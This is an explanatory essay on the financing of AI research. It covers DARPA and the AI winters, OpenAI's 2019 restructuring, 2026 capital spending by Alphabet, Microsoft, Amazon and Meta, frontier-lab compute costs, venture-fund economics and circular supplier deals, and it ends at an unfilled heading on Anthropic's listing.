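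Expert systems were brittle, meaning that a small change in knowledge or working practice could make a program useless. DARPA had hired Feigenbaum's two firms, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build a general-purpose system that customers could fill with their own rules. The first contracts were worth $1.8 million and $1.3 million. Neither firm succeeded, and both went back to building custom systems for one client at a time. Investors lost patience as products failed to arrive.

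Cuts at DARPA followed under Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist who took over its computing office in September 1987. He doubted that AI had yet found any general principles and thought expert systems owed their successes to clever programming. He reduced the office's AI and robotics budget from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Roland and Shiman attribute the cuts to both the slump in commercial AI and Schwartz's views.

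So private money left first this time. Total federal AI spending was still growing in 1988, after the market for LISP machines had begun to collapse. Strategic Computing had already lost funds in 1986, when Congress was trying to reduce the deficit and DARPA had only $104 million to use of the $142 million it had requested. But those cuts affected research across the defence department, and the programme's AI section lost just $1.7 million of its $21.5 million and more than recovered it the next year.

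Public funders could wait longer than investors, but they eventually reacted to the same disappointment. Japan let its Fifth Generation project end in 1992 without the commercial success it had hoped for. DARPA's budget for information sciences, which included its remaining basic research on AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, sees a wider pattern in which commercial hopes drive AI booms and the busts then damage research funding as well as business investment.

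### Neural networks and the return of industry

Neural networks, the technology that brought companies back, had benefited little from the expert-systems boom. They learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units, so nobody has to write their rules. Geoffrey Hinton, one of their leading advocates, left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked the military funding of American AI research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which combines government money with private donations, supported him there. In 2004 it began a programme under Hinton that brought together neural-network researchers from several countries while most of the field had other interests.

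In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in ImageNet, an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs. Their network, AlexNet, left the right label out of its top five guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky had trained AlexNet in five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games, hardware that almost any university department could afford.

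Technology companies immediately began competing for people who could do this work. Hinton and the students formed a company with no products, and Google bought it in 2013, reportedly for $44 million. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company that investors had funded since 2010. Press reports of the price ranged from $400 million to $650 million.

The annual support that followed the purchase mattered more for research than the purchase itself. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and in that year's accounts its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. Few venture investors at the time would have covered losses of that size for a laboratory with hardly any outside customers. Strategic Computing's annual cost at its height was less than half of DeepMind's 2019 loss, even after adjusting for inflation.

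### OpenAI's change of structure in 2019

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, partly because its founders worried about a few companies controlling advanced AI. Its backers, who included Elon Musk and Sam Altman, announced pledges of $1 billion. OpenAI later said it had actually received about $130 million in donations.

OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its total spending and not yet its largest cost. Much of the rest went on researchers whom Google and Facebook were also trying to hire. But OpenAI expected its compute needs to grow quickly. It calculated in 2018 that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold each year. By then, its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year and could not raise that much from donations. Musk,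 one of the largest donors, left the board in February 2018.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could sell stakes to investors, controlled by the original non-profit. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the non-profit. OpenAI also made the change so that it could offer staff a share in future profits. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and OpenAI agreed to run its work on Microsoft's cloud, an early case of circular financing.

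Microsoft's single investment equalled DARPA's ten years of spending on Strategic Computing in nominal dollars, or about half of it after adjusting for inflation. Later cost increases support OpenAI's reasoning, although compute grew more slowly than its 2018 figure implied. GPT-4, trained in 2022, reportedly cost more than $100 million to develop (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025, *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*). That is nearly as much as all the donations OpenAI had received. A non-profit could still have done useful AI research on that income, but it could not have kept training the largest models.

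Researchers, like funding, shifted toward industry. Taufer and colleagues report that the share of new American AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) cites a finding that companies produced all ten of the largest models in 2023. In Houssard's own sample of papers with published code, however, purely academic teams still wrote the majority.

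### Did government create the field and industry harvest it?

Advocates of public funding often describe AI as a government creation that companies later exploited. Taufer and colleagues, who write for an association of computing researchers with a stake in federal grants, stress public support going back to the 1950s. Waltz, a research executive at the electronics company NEC, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that products such as fraud detection and speech recognition "would not exist today without the sustained federal support" of basic research. His support carries some extra weight because he worked in industry.

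Federal money provided the "vast majority" of universities' computing research funds, according to the National Research Council. The government's share of all American computing research was smaller, and fell from about two-thirds in the 1950s to half in 1965, a quarter in the mid-1970s and 15% by 1979, Roland and Shiman report. AI depended on public money long after the rest of computing had found private funders, most likely because it had so little to sell.

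Speech recognition is the best-documented case, and its funding shifted repeatedly between companies and government. Bell Labs built systems that recognised single spoken digits in the 1950s. In the 1970s, a DARPA programme supported Carnegie Mellon, where two graduate students, James and Janet Baker, used the statistics of sounds and word sequences while most colleagues programmed in rules of grammar. Part of the mathematics came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which worked for the government. The Bakers joined IBM in 1975, found it slow to sell anything, and moved to a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, which soon gave up on speech. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982 and supported it with custom work, early products and, from 1986, DARPA contracts. Its dictation program for continuous speech went on sale in 1997.

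IBM also did original research during those years. Its speech group, under Frederick Jelinek, developed statistical models that estimate the next word from the words before it. Today's large language models perform the same basic task with neural networks. IBM kept funding this research after DARPA ended its own programme in the 1970s.

Yann LeCun joined Bell Labs in 1988 and developed convolutional networks, which recognise images by looking for the same small visual patterns across the whole picture. AT&T used them to read handwritten cheques, and AlexNet was a larger network of the same kind. Company money helped to develop this design, while Canadian public money helped to sustain university research on neural networks more broadly.

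Xerox is a weaker example for AI, because its Palo Alto Research Center, which opened in 1970, contributed mostly to personal computing and networks. Xerox hired Robert Taylor, a former head of ARPA's computing office, and many researchers whom ARPA had supported. Unusually for a company, it then paid for a decade of original work from which Apple and others made more money than Xerox did.

Government deserves most of the credit for keeping AI research going when it had few customers, and for training the people who did it. IBM's retreat in about 1960 suggests that companies alone would not have paid for the research in those years, although nobody can know what they would have done without ARPA. Companies did supply some of the founding ideas and several of the methods that eventually worked. Google, for example, paid for the work that produced the transformer, the neural-network design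 on which GPT-4 and most other large language models depend. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published it in 2017.

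## Corporate budgets for research, data centres and chips

Google paid for the work behind the transformer mostly with advertising revenue, and large companies still finance most of their AI research from their profitable businesses. Their computers now cost far more, and in the third quarter of 2026 Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, each spent more on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets than their operations generated in cash, so they needed savings or outside money to cover the difference.

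### From advertising profit to data centres

Alphabet's Google Services division, which includes Search and YouTube, made an operating profit of $39.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026). The cloud division made $11.1 billion, three times as much as a year earlier (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026).

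Operating profit is revenue minus running costs, which include R&D spending on researchers and their experiments. Alphabet's two main divisions made a combined operating profit of $50.3 billion, but the company as a whole made $40.6 billion. The $9.7 billion difference went on experimental businesses and central costs. The central costs include developing Alphabet's general AI models, as well as unrelated items such as some legal fines.

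Spending on data centres and chips reduces profit only gradually, through depreciation, so investors who want to see its immediate effect look at free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capex. In that quarter Alphabet reported a net profit of $26.5 billion and a free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion.

A company in this position can use its savings, stop buying back its own shares, borrow, or sell new shares. Alphabet bought back no shares in the quarter, borrowed $28.7 billion by issuing notes and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. A company can also rent data centres that someone else owns. Meta is putting up 20% of the $41 billion expected cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will start renting them in 2028 and 2029, according to Fitzgerald. That leaves about $33 billion for other investors, whom Meta will repay through rent.

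### Microsoft's accounts, line by line

Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report that American law requires of listed companies, covers the year to 30 June 2026.

| Line in the accounts | Year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $281.7bn | $331.8bn |
| R&D expense | $32.5bn | $35.6bn |
| Operating profit | $128.5bn | $155.2bn |
| Cash from operations | $136.2bn | $182.9bn |
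| Capex paid in cash | $64.6bn | $115.9bn |
| Assets acquired through finance leases | $20.5bn | $24.6bn |
| Depreciation of property and equipment | $22.0bn | $34.3bn |

R&D expense includes product developers' pay, outside contractors, AI training and depreciation of research equipment. About 77,000 of Microsoft's 223,000 employees work in product R&D. Microsoft's R&D expense rose by 9%, more slowly than its revenue. The company attributes the increase to computing capacity, AI talent and data, but also to write-downs and related costs in its Xbox games business. A rise in R&D expense can therefore partly reflect an old project losing value.

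Microsoft's capex rose by 80% and reached 35% of revenue. This cash figure excludes some of the hardware. Microsoft obtained another $24.6 billion of assets through finance leases, which are long rental contracts that accountants treat much like purchases with borrowed money. By June 2026 it owed $66.6 billion on these leases, compared with $40.3 billion on its bonds. Capex also excludes cash spent on helping to secure server components, which Microsoft records under "other" investing. That line went from a $2.3 billion inflow to a $19.9 billion outflow.

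Microsoft's depreciation was less than a third of its capital expenditure. The company writes off servers and network equipment over two to six years, so most of the cost of what it bought in 2026 has yet to reduce its profit. Part of the depreciation is already included in R&D expense, and most of the rest is probably included in the cost of serving customers.

After capex, Microsoft had $67.0 billion of free cash flow, down slightly from $71.6 billion the year before. It paid $48.7 billion of this to shareholders through dividends and buybacks. Lower taxes helped its cash flow, as income tax payments fell from $28.7 billion to $21.2 billion. The research tax credit saved Microsoft $1.5 billion, equal to about 4% of its R&D expense.

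### What the filings leave out

Microsoft's accounts don't have enough detail to work out how much it spends on AI research. The company doesn't divide R&D expense between AI and other work, or between research and routine product development. Its definition of R&D expense includes AI training, but it gives no separate figure for it. The $35.6 billion is therefore an upper limit on Microsoft's AI research expense that year, and the accounts give no useful lower limit. Microsoft also doesn't say how much of its capex is for research.

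The figures for each division can also mislead. Microsoft splits the cost of AI infrastructure and training among its divisions mainly in proportion to their gross margin, which is revenue minus the direct cost of sales. The division that sells Office software and runs LinkedIn produced 51% of gross margin in the year to June 2026, so it would bear about half of a cost split this way, even if the cloud division used most of the computers. Microsoft also considers it impracticable to identify depreciation by division.

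A new American accounting standard will require Microsoft, from its 2028 financial year, to show how much of each main expense consists of employee pay, depreciation and a few other items. Readers will then be able to separate staff costs from equipment costs within R&D, but they still won't know which staff work on AI.

### Capex in 2026

The four largest spenders have all raised their planned spending since January. The table's guidance figures, which are the forecasts that companies give investors, come from Fitzgerald.

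| Company | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October | Third quarter of 2026 | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | About $220bn | $78.7bn | +118% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175bn–$185bn | $195bn–$205bn | $51.4bn | +114% |
| Microsoft | More than $140bn (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170bn | $45.2bn | About +30% |
| Meta | $115bn–$135bn | $135bn–$145bn | $34.9bn | +80% |

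Microsoft's quarterly figure comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), and its 30% growth rate is derived from the total for the four companies. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) gives a lower figure for the same quarter, $39.4 billion, but says Microsoft's spending more than doubled. The sources most likely differ because the lower figure counts only cash paid for property and equipment, while the higher one also includes finance leases.

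The guidance also implies very high spending in the final quarter. Alphabet had spent $132 billion by the end of September, so it would need to spend another $63–73 billion by the end of December. Meta would need to spend $49–59 billion, compared with $34.9 billion in the third quarter. Delays are possible, and Microsoft has already cut its forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. But Amazon and Alphabet expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in total that year.

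### Spending more than operations bring in

Alphabet's capex in the third quarter was 121% of its cash from operations. The company had its first quarter of negative cash flow in the spring, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon's free cash flow over twelve months fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, Chittum reports, and Meta's was negative in the third quarter. Microsoft's remained positive, as the company generated $58 billion from operations and spent $39.4 billion on capex.

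Part of Alphabet's shortfall was temporary. Changes in items such as unpaid customer bills, taxes and inventory used up $17.4 billion of cash in the quarter, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier. Alphabet was building up stocks of its own AI chips to sell as complete systems, and it paid a fine to the European Commission. Without the $17.4 billion, cash from operations would have covered capex. Over the first nine months of the year, which smooths out some of these swings, Alphabet generated $127.1 billion of cash from operations and spent $132.0 billion on capex.

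Ehsan adds up the same nine months for the four companies and Oracle, another large seller of cloud computing. The five spent $556.9 billion on capex and generated $542.9 billion in cash from operations. The $14 billion deficit was the first in records going back to 2011, compared with a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier. Without Oracle, and over a full twelve months, the other four still had a combined free cash flow of $62.4 billion, down from $209.1 billion, according to Fitzgerald. As a group, the companies now spend roughly all their cash from operations on capex, leaving little for shareholders.

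With this change, the five companies cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion, although they raised dividends slightly. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in October 2026, which Ehsan describes as its first dollar bond sale since 2017.

### Commitments for later years

Capex shows what companies have already bought. They have promised to spend much more.

At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the $1.08 trillion total includes payments due after 2031. Three months earlier, Alphabet had reported $811 billion, according to *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion* (Chang, 2026). The increase was between 14% and 33%, depending on whether the June figure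 included leases and other obligations. The June commitments included about $51 billion for backstopping other companies' data centres, according to Fortune. A backstop usually commits a company to pay only if someone else does not, so Alphabet may never have to spend all of that $51 billion.

Microsoft had obligations of $743.8 billion in June 2026:

- $443.5 billion for leases, of which $329.1 billion was for leases that had not yet begun, mainly on data centres
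- $194.1 billion for purchases, also mainly for data centres
- $71.7 billion for debt and interest
- $34.6 billion for construction

About $242 billion falls due by June 2027, well above the $182.9 billion that Microsoft's operations brought in during the previous year.

These commitments overlap with future capex and shouldn't be added to it. Some of the purchases, such as the chip systems that Alphabet sells, will bring in revenue directly. But the commitments limit how fast a company can cut spending. Alphabet's commitments equal about six years of its current cash from operations, and Microsoft's equal about four.

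### How frontier labs spend

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for research with revenue from their AI models and money from investors, since they have no advertising or office software business to fund it. OpenAI's revenue was reportedly $3.7 billion in 2024 and about $13 billion in 2025, which can be compared with Epoch AI's estimates of the company's compute spending.

| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
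| Revenue | $3.7bn | About $13bn |
| Compute for R&D | $4.0bn | $8.3bn |
| Compute for serving users | $1.8bn | $8.0bn |

OpenAI spent more on compute than it earned in revenue in both years, though the ratio fell from about 157% to 125%. R&D compute fell from 108% of revenue to 64%, while the cost of serving users, many of whom pay nothing, rose from 49% to 62%. Sales growth has therefore made research easier to afford, but the products still leave a fairly thin margin to fund it. Epoch AI's higher estimates of R&D compute would make the improvement look larger.

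Epoch AI estimates that final training runs, which produce the models a lab releases, accounted for a minority of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024, probably less than $1 billion. The rest went on experiments, trial runs, failed attempts and unreleased models. Published training costs for single models, such as the $100 million or more reported for GPT-4, can therefore leave out most of the research spending behind them.

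OpenAI's spending has since grown quickly. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including a share of OpenAI's sales. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's entire compute bill for 2025.

Anthropic seems to be in a stronger position. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public (*Form S-1*, 2026), reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Mowshowitz attributes its reported loss of about $80 billion to an accounting revaluation of notes as the company's value rose. The larger risk is that Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of compute, six times the cash it had, and can meet those commitments only if revenue keeps growing fast or investors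 provide much more money.

### How firms choose projects

A government agency usually asks outside experts to judge a research proposal, while in a company, managers decide and can move money within weeks. Microsoft's chief executive uses each division's operating profit to allocate resources in the annual plan. But a research group has no profit to report, so its budget depends on what senior managers expect from it.

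Compute is often the scarce resource in AI research. Teams typically test an idea on small models first and check whether the benefit persists as the models get larger. Managers then reserve the expensive runs for the few ideas that pass these tests, which helps to explain why experiments use so much more compute than final training.

Researchers also compete with customers for the same machines. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. In a shortage, a company that uses a chip for an experiment gives up the rent a customer would have paid. This can leave researchers with less compute than they were promised. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had then secured, spread over four years, to a team studying how to control AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote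 that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Competition also affects labs' choices. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A lab that believes this will put research on automating its own work ahead of almost anything else.

### Why companies pay for basic research

A company that cares only about profit has good reasons to avoid basic research, because nobody can predict the results and rivals can use them. In 1959 the economist Richard Nelson argued that companies with many different products were the most likely to pay for it, since they had a better chance of finding a use for an unexpected discovery. Google and Microsoft fit this description. A better language model can improve search, office software and cloud services.

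Basic research also helps companies recruit. Many scientists want to publish and to work on questions they find interesting, and some will accept lower pay to do so. In a 2004 study, the economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to biologists and found that employers who let them do and publish science tended to offer lower pay. The effect is hard to see in AI because pay has risen so much, but the freedom to publish helped attract researchers to industrial AI laboratories in the 2010s.

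A third reason is that companies need their own researchers to make use of other people's discoveries, an ability that Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal named "absorptive capacity" in 1990. Google, for example, already had a group working on large neural networks when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, so it had people who could judge the result's importance. Research can also improve a company's reputation. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its researchers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and brought Google publicity.

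These reasons did not prevent corporate science from declining in other industries. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi, 2018) found that scientists at large American companies in a range of industries published less over time between 1980 and 2006. Investors also came to place less value on a company's scientific research, while the value they placed on its patents stayed about the same. Companies still wanted scientific results to use in inventions but were less willing to produce them. The paper links the change to globalisation and to companies concentrating on fewer lines of business. Both fit Nelson's argument, because a narrower company has fewer uses for a surprising result and foreign competition leaves it less profit to spend on research.

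Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer found in 2021 that companies do more research when they use it in their own inventions and less when rivals use it. Google's research helped a rival when OpenAI built ChatGPT on the transformer, a design Google had published.

Unlike the industries in the 2018 study, AI companies have so far expanded their research, probably because their businesses are broad and very profitable and they can use new findings within months. If competition reduces their profits, or if rivals copy their discoveries too easily, they will face the same pressures as those industries. They may also respond by keeping research secret instead of doing less of it, and publication counts would not distinguish between the two.

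### Can the spending last?

Demand is the best reason to think so. Google Cloud's revenue rose by 103% in the third quarter of 2026, and revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose by 48%. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Customers have signed contracts that should bring Microsoft $684 billion, about 30% of it within a year. Profits have also kept up. Google Cloud's quarterly operating profit rose by $7.5 billion over the year, while depreciation across all of Alphabet rose by $2.8 billion.

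The largest companies can also borrow much more. Microsoft had the highest possible credit rating in June 2026, and its bonds, including the $25 billion it added in October, amount to less than five months of cash from operations. Many investors seem willing to wait. Mark Schilsky of JPMorgan, quoted by Ehsan, said they care "so much more about EPS than FCF" (earnings per share than free cash flow).

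Earnings look good partly because companies spread the cost of infrastructure over later years as depreciation. About 65% of Alphabet's infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and network equipment, which it depreciates over six years. If the other 35% went on buildings that last 20 years, that quarter's purchases will add about $1.6 billion to depreciation in each later quarter. If Alphabet kept spending at this rate for six years, its quarterly depreciation would rise from $8.4 billion to about $39 billion, close to its current quarterly operating profit of $40.6 billion. Alphabet would then need about $30 billion more profit before depreciation each quarter to keep operating profit at its current level, and it plans to increase its spending.

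The older businesses that pay for this spending are growing more slowly. Growth in Google's search revenue fell from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, according to Chittum. Clicks on Google's ads grew by 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, argues that AI is making people search more and says growth in queries is the highest in five years, but more searches help pay for data centres only if people also click on the ads.

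Some of the demand also depends on the AI labs. OpenAI provided about 7% of Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2026, and it has been spending far more than it earns. If investors stopped funding the labs, cloud companies would lose sales but still owe rent on the data centres they had leased to serve the labs. Stock-market investors have already become less patient. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% the day after its third-quarter results, erasing about $500 billion of market value.

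The threat is mostly to data centre construction. Microsoft made $155 billion in operating profit after paying for all its R&D, so it could stop expanding its data centres and still afford its researchers and the machines it already owns. Capex can't keep growing at its 2026 rate for many years unless AI revenue grows about as fast. Frontier labs are more exposed than the large companies because compute is their main research cost and they have promised to buy far more of it than they can yet pay for.

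## Venture capital and other start-up equity

Frontier labs pay for much of their computing by selling shares. Venture capital developed around much smaller companies. A typical fund has about ten years to return a profit to its investors, and few funds are large enough to lead the rounds that OpenAI and Anthropic raised in 2026. Cloud companies, chipmakers, state-owned investment funds and asset managers supplied much of the money in those rounds.

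### How a venture fund works

A venture capital firm raises a fund from pension funds, university endowments, insurers and wealthy families. These investors, called limited partners, each commit a fixed sum, which the firm draws on over the first few years as it finds companies to back. After about ten years, or a little longer if the investors agree, the firm must sell the fund's holdings and return the money. It typically charges about 2% of the commitments each year and keeps 20% of any profit.

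Venture capital funds invest in companies in stages and can decline to continue before each new round. According to the OECD, seed money usually pays for a proof of concept and the development of an AI model. Early-stage rounds pay for turning the result into a product with customers, and later rounds pay for expansion.

That right to stop is valuable. Suppose a project costs $5 million and has a 10% chance of becoming a company worth $40 million. An investor who pays for everything at the start loses $1 million on average. Now suppose a trial costing $500,000 comes first, one project in five passes it, and half of those that pass succeed. The chance of success is still 10%, but the investor spends the other $4.5 million only after a pass:

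0.2 × (0.5 × $40m − $4.5m) − $0.5m = $2.6m average profit

Funding a start-up in stages works best when a cheap, quick trial reveals a lot, as it often does in software. It helps much less when investors must pay for a full-size power plant or training run to learn whether an idea works.

### The arithmetic of a small fund

A $100 million fund might pay $20 million in fees over its life and put $4 million into each of 20 companies. Suppose its investors want to triple their money, a return of about 12% a year over ten years. Because the venture capital firm keeps a fifth of the profit, the companies must return $350 million to the fund.

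| Outcome | Companies | Invested | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 10 | $40m | $0 |
| Investment returned | 6 | $24m | $24m |
| Five times the investment | 3 | $12m | $60m |
| One large success | 1 | $4m | $266m needed |
| Total | 20 | $80m | $350m |

The one large success has to return about 66 times what the fund invested in it. If the fund still owns 10% of the company when it sells, the company must be worth roughly $2.7 billion. Without that success, the investors get back $84 million of their $100 million.

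The firm can't know which company will succeed, so it looks for 20 that could each become very large. A research company certain to be worth $100 million in ten years would be a poor choice, since a 10% stake would bring in only $10 million.

Slow projects are a poor fit for venture funds for a similar reason. Getting back ten times the investment is a return of 58% a year if it takes five years, 26% if it takes ten and 17% if it takes fifteen, by which time the fund should have closed. Young companies rarely pay dividends, so the fund also needs someone to buy its shares, either another company or the public through a stock-market listing. A fund may earn nothing from a scientific discovery that anyone can use, even if the discovery is very valuable to society.

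Stanford, Zheng and Gao (2026), analysts at the data firm PitchBook, report in the first-quarter *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* that the median venture fund started in the past decade has paid out less than its investors put in. Some of those funds are still young, but many older holdings also remain unsold. Nearly 45% of American unicorns, private companies worth at least $1 billion, raised their first venture round in 2016 or earlier. Since 2022, investors have paid $169 billion more into venture funds than they have received, according to PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook*.

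### How AI departs from the model

Most AI deals still look like ordinary venture capital. In the OECD's data for 2025, the median deal was $5 million, and just over three-quarters of deals were early-stage rounds. But deals above $100 million accounted for 73% of the value, those above $1 billion for almost half, and the five largest for nearly $63 billion of the $258.7 billion total. Firms in IT infrastructure and hosting, including Anthropic and xAI, received 42% of the total.

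The largest rounds grew much larger in early 2026. OpenAI raised $122 billion in the first quarter, Anthropic $30.6 billion and xAI $20 billion, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2026). OpenAI's round was 37% of the venture capital invested worldwide that quarter. In the second quarter Anthropic raised another $65 billion, and the next largest rounds were Prometheus's $12 billion and the Chinese lab DeepSeek's $7.4 billion. The largest rounds in the third quarter were smaller, at $5 billion each, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026), which uses Crunchbase data.

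The table covers all venture capital, including deals outside AI.

| Period in 2026 | Area | Total | Share taken by the largest deals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | World | $330.9bn | Ten rounds of $2bn or more: 62% | KPMG |
| First quarter | United States | $267.2bn | Five largest: 73% | Stanford and colleagues |
| Second quarter | World | $227.4bn | Ten largest: 46% | KPMG |
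| Third quarter | World | $159bn | 27 rounds of $1bn or more: about a third | International Business Times |

AI companies received 86% of American venture money in the first half of the year, according to the Monitor's second-quarter edition, also by Stanford, Zheng and Gao (2026). The share for the first nine months was 82.7%, according to *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026). Together, these figures imply a share of about 69% in the third quarter alone, if PitchBook didn't revise its earlier figures much.

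The giant rounds don't seem to have taken money away from smaller ones. The share of American venture investment going to deals under $100 million fell from 33.1% in 2025 to 12.5% in the first half of 2026, but those deals still raised $51.4 billion in those six months, almost the same pace as in 2025. First-time fundraisings were on course for a record. Smaller companies may still find it harder to hire or to buy computing power because a few rivals have so much cash.

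Small AI companies have also become expensive. In the first half of 2026, the median AI start-up raising a Series A, usually the first round after seed funding, was worth $83 million before the new money, compared with $44 million for other start-ups. An investor who pays nearly twice as much for the same stake needs the company to end up worth nearly twice as much to make the same return.

Headline amounts can exaggerate how much a company has received. Stanford and colleagues found that investors had already committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round before it took place. The round valued Anthropic at $900 billion before the new money, compared with about $380 billion after its previous round three months earlier. Investors in the previous round had more than doubled their money on paper, but they couldn't yet sell freely.

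### Who supplies the largest rounds

American venture funds raised $67 billion from their own investors in 2025, according to NVCA, while start-ups took in $320 billion. Funds can also spend money raised in earlier years, but the five largest American deals in the first quarter of 2026 came to $195.6 billion, nearly three times what the funds raised in all of 2025.

Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI's $122 billion round, and Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to invest $30 billion each. These commitments made up 90% of the total, but $35 billion of Amazon's depended on conditions that OpenAI had not yet met.

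Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, have mattered more to OpenAI's rivals. GIC, which manages part of Singapore's reserves, and the investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's round in February 2026. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, also took a large part. Qatar's sovereign fund and the American asset manager Fidelity joined xAI's $20 billion round in January 2026.

None of these investors has to follow the ten-year timetable. A cloud company that buys shares in a lab may also win a customer for its data centres and the right to sell the lab's models. Chipmakers want to sell chips. Gulf states want income for when oil earnings fall, and some also want data centres at home. Asset managers have the most conventional aim, to buy shares before a listing and see them rise.

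The *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 gives venture firms a bigger role and says they largely propped up the top of the market. Corporate investors took part in only 21.3% of American deals that year. But that percentage counts a $5 million round the same as a $40 billion one, and it predates OpenAI's $122 billion round. Some of the disagreement may come from how investors are classified, since SoftBank has made AI investments through a vehicle that resembles a very large venture fund.

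In the second-quarter Monitor, bankers at J.P. Morgan compare investment in frontier labs to private infrastructure finance, because investors commit huge sums for long periods and care about access to compute. The comparison fits the size of the investments better than their risk. A toll road or power line usually has predictable customers, while a lab must keep improving its models to retain its revenue.

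### Two circular deals

In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, which would run on Nvidia's chips. If both invested the full amount, their $15 billion would cover half of Anthropic's bill, and the rest would have to come from customers or other investors.

The suppliers invested again when Anthropic listed a year later. Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC together bought $26.0 billion of shares in a private sale, according to Anthropic (2026). They paid the same $83 a share as the public. The announcement doesn't link the investment to any purchase, but all seven companies supply computing or parts for it.

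In AMD's agreement with OpenAI, announced in October 2025, equity goes in the opposite direction, from the chip supplier to its customer. OpenAI agreed to install, over several years, AMD chips that would use six gigawatts of power, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages, as it installs the chips and as AMD's share price passes set targets. The last target is $600 a share, which would make the full holding worth $96 billion. AMD puts no cash into OpenAI, but OpenAI could sell the shares to help pay for the chips. AMD's other shareholders bear the cost because they end up owning a smaller part of the company.

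Jim Chanos, an investor who bets against companies he considers overvalued, asked why sellers keep subsidising buyers if demand for computing is unlimited. Sceptics like him also worry that losses would spread, because a supplier whose customer fails loses both its investment and its future sales to that customer.

Defenders of AMD's deal with OpenAI see the shares as a large discount for an important customer, which is common in many industries. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, argues that the shares give OpenAI a reason to help AMD's chips succeed. AMD gives up most of the shares only if OpenAI installs the chips and AMD's value rises, so AMD risks less than a lender would. The deal also gives a lab that is short of computing power access to it sooner.

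Anthropic's figures support the defenders on one point. According to *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개* (Lee, 2026), a Korean analysis of the listing, its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Customers were therefore paying Anthropic much more than its suppliers had invested in it. But Anthropic has also promised to buy $498 billion of computing under contracts it can't cancel, which is more than seven years of revenue at that rate. The suppliers' $26 billion would cover about 5% of that. If growth stalls, the suppliers' recorded orders will be worth less than they look, whether or not the suppliers own shares.

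The sceptics have a stronger case with OpenAI, because its computing costs exceeded its revenue in both 2024 and 2025, and Amazon and Nvidia provided two-thirds of its record funding round.

### The Anthropic listing

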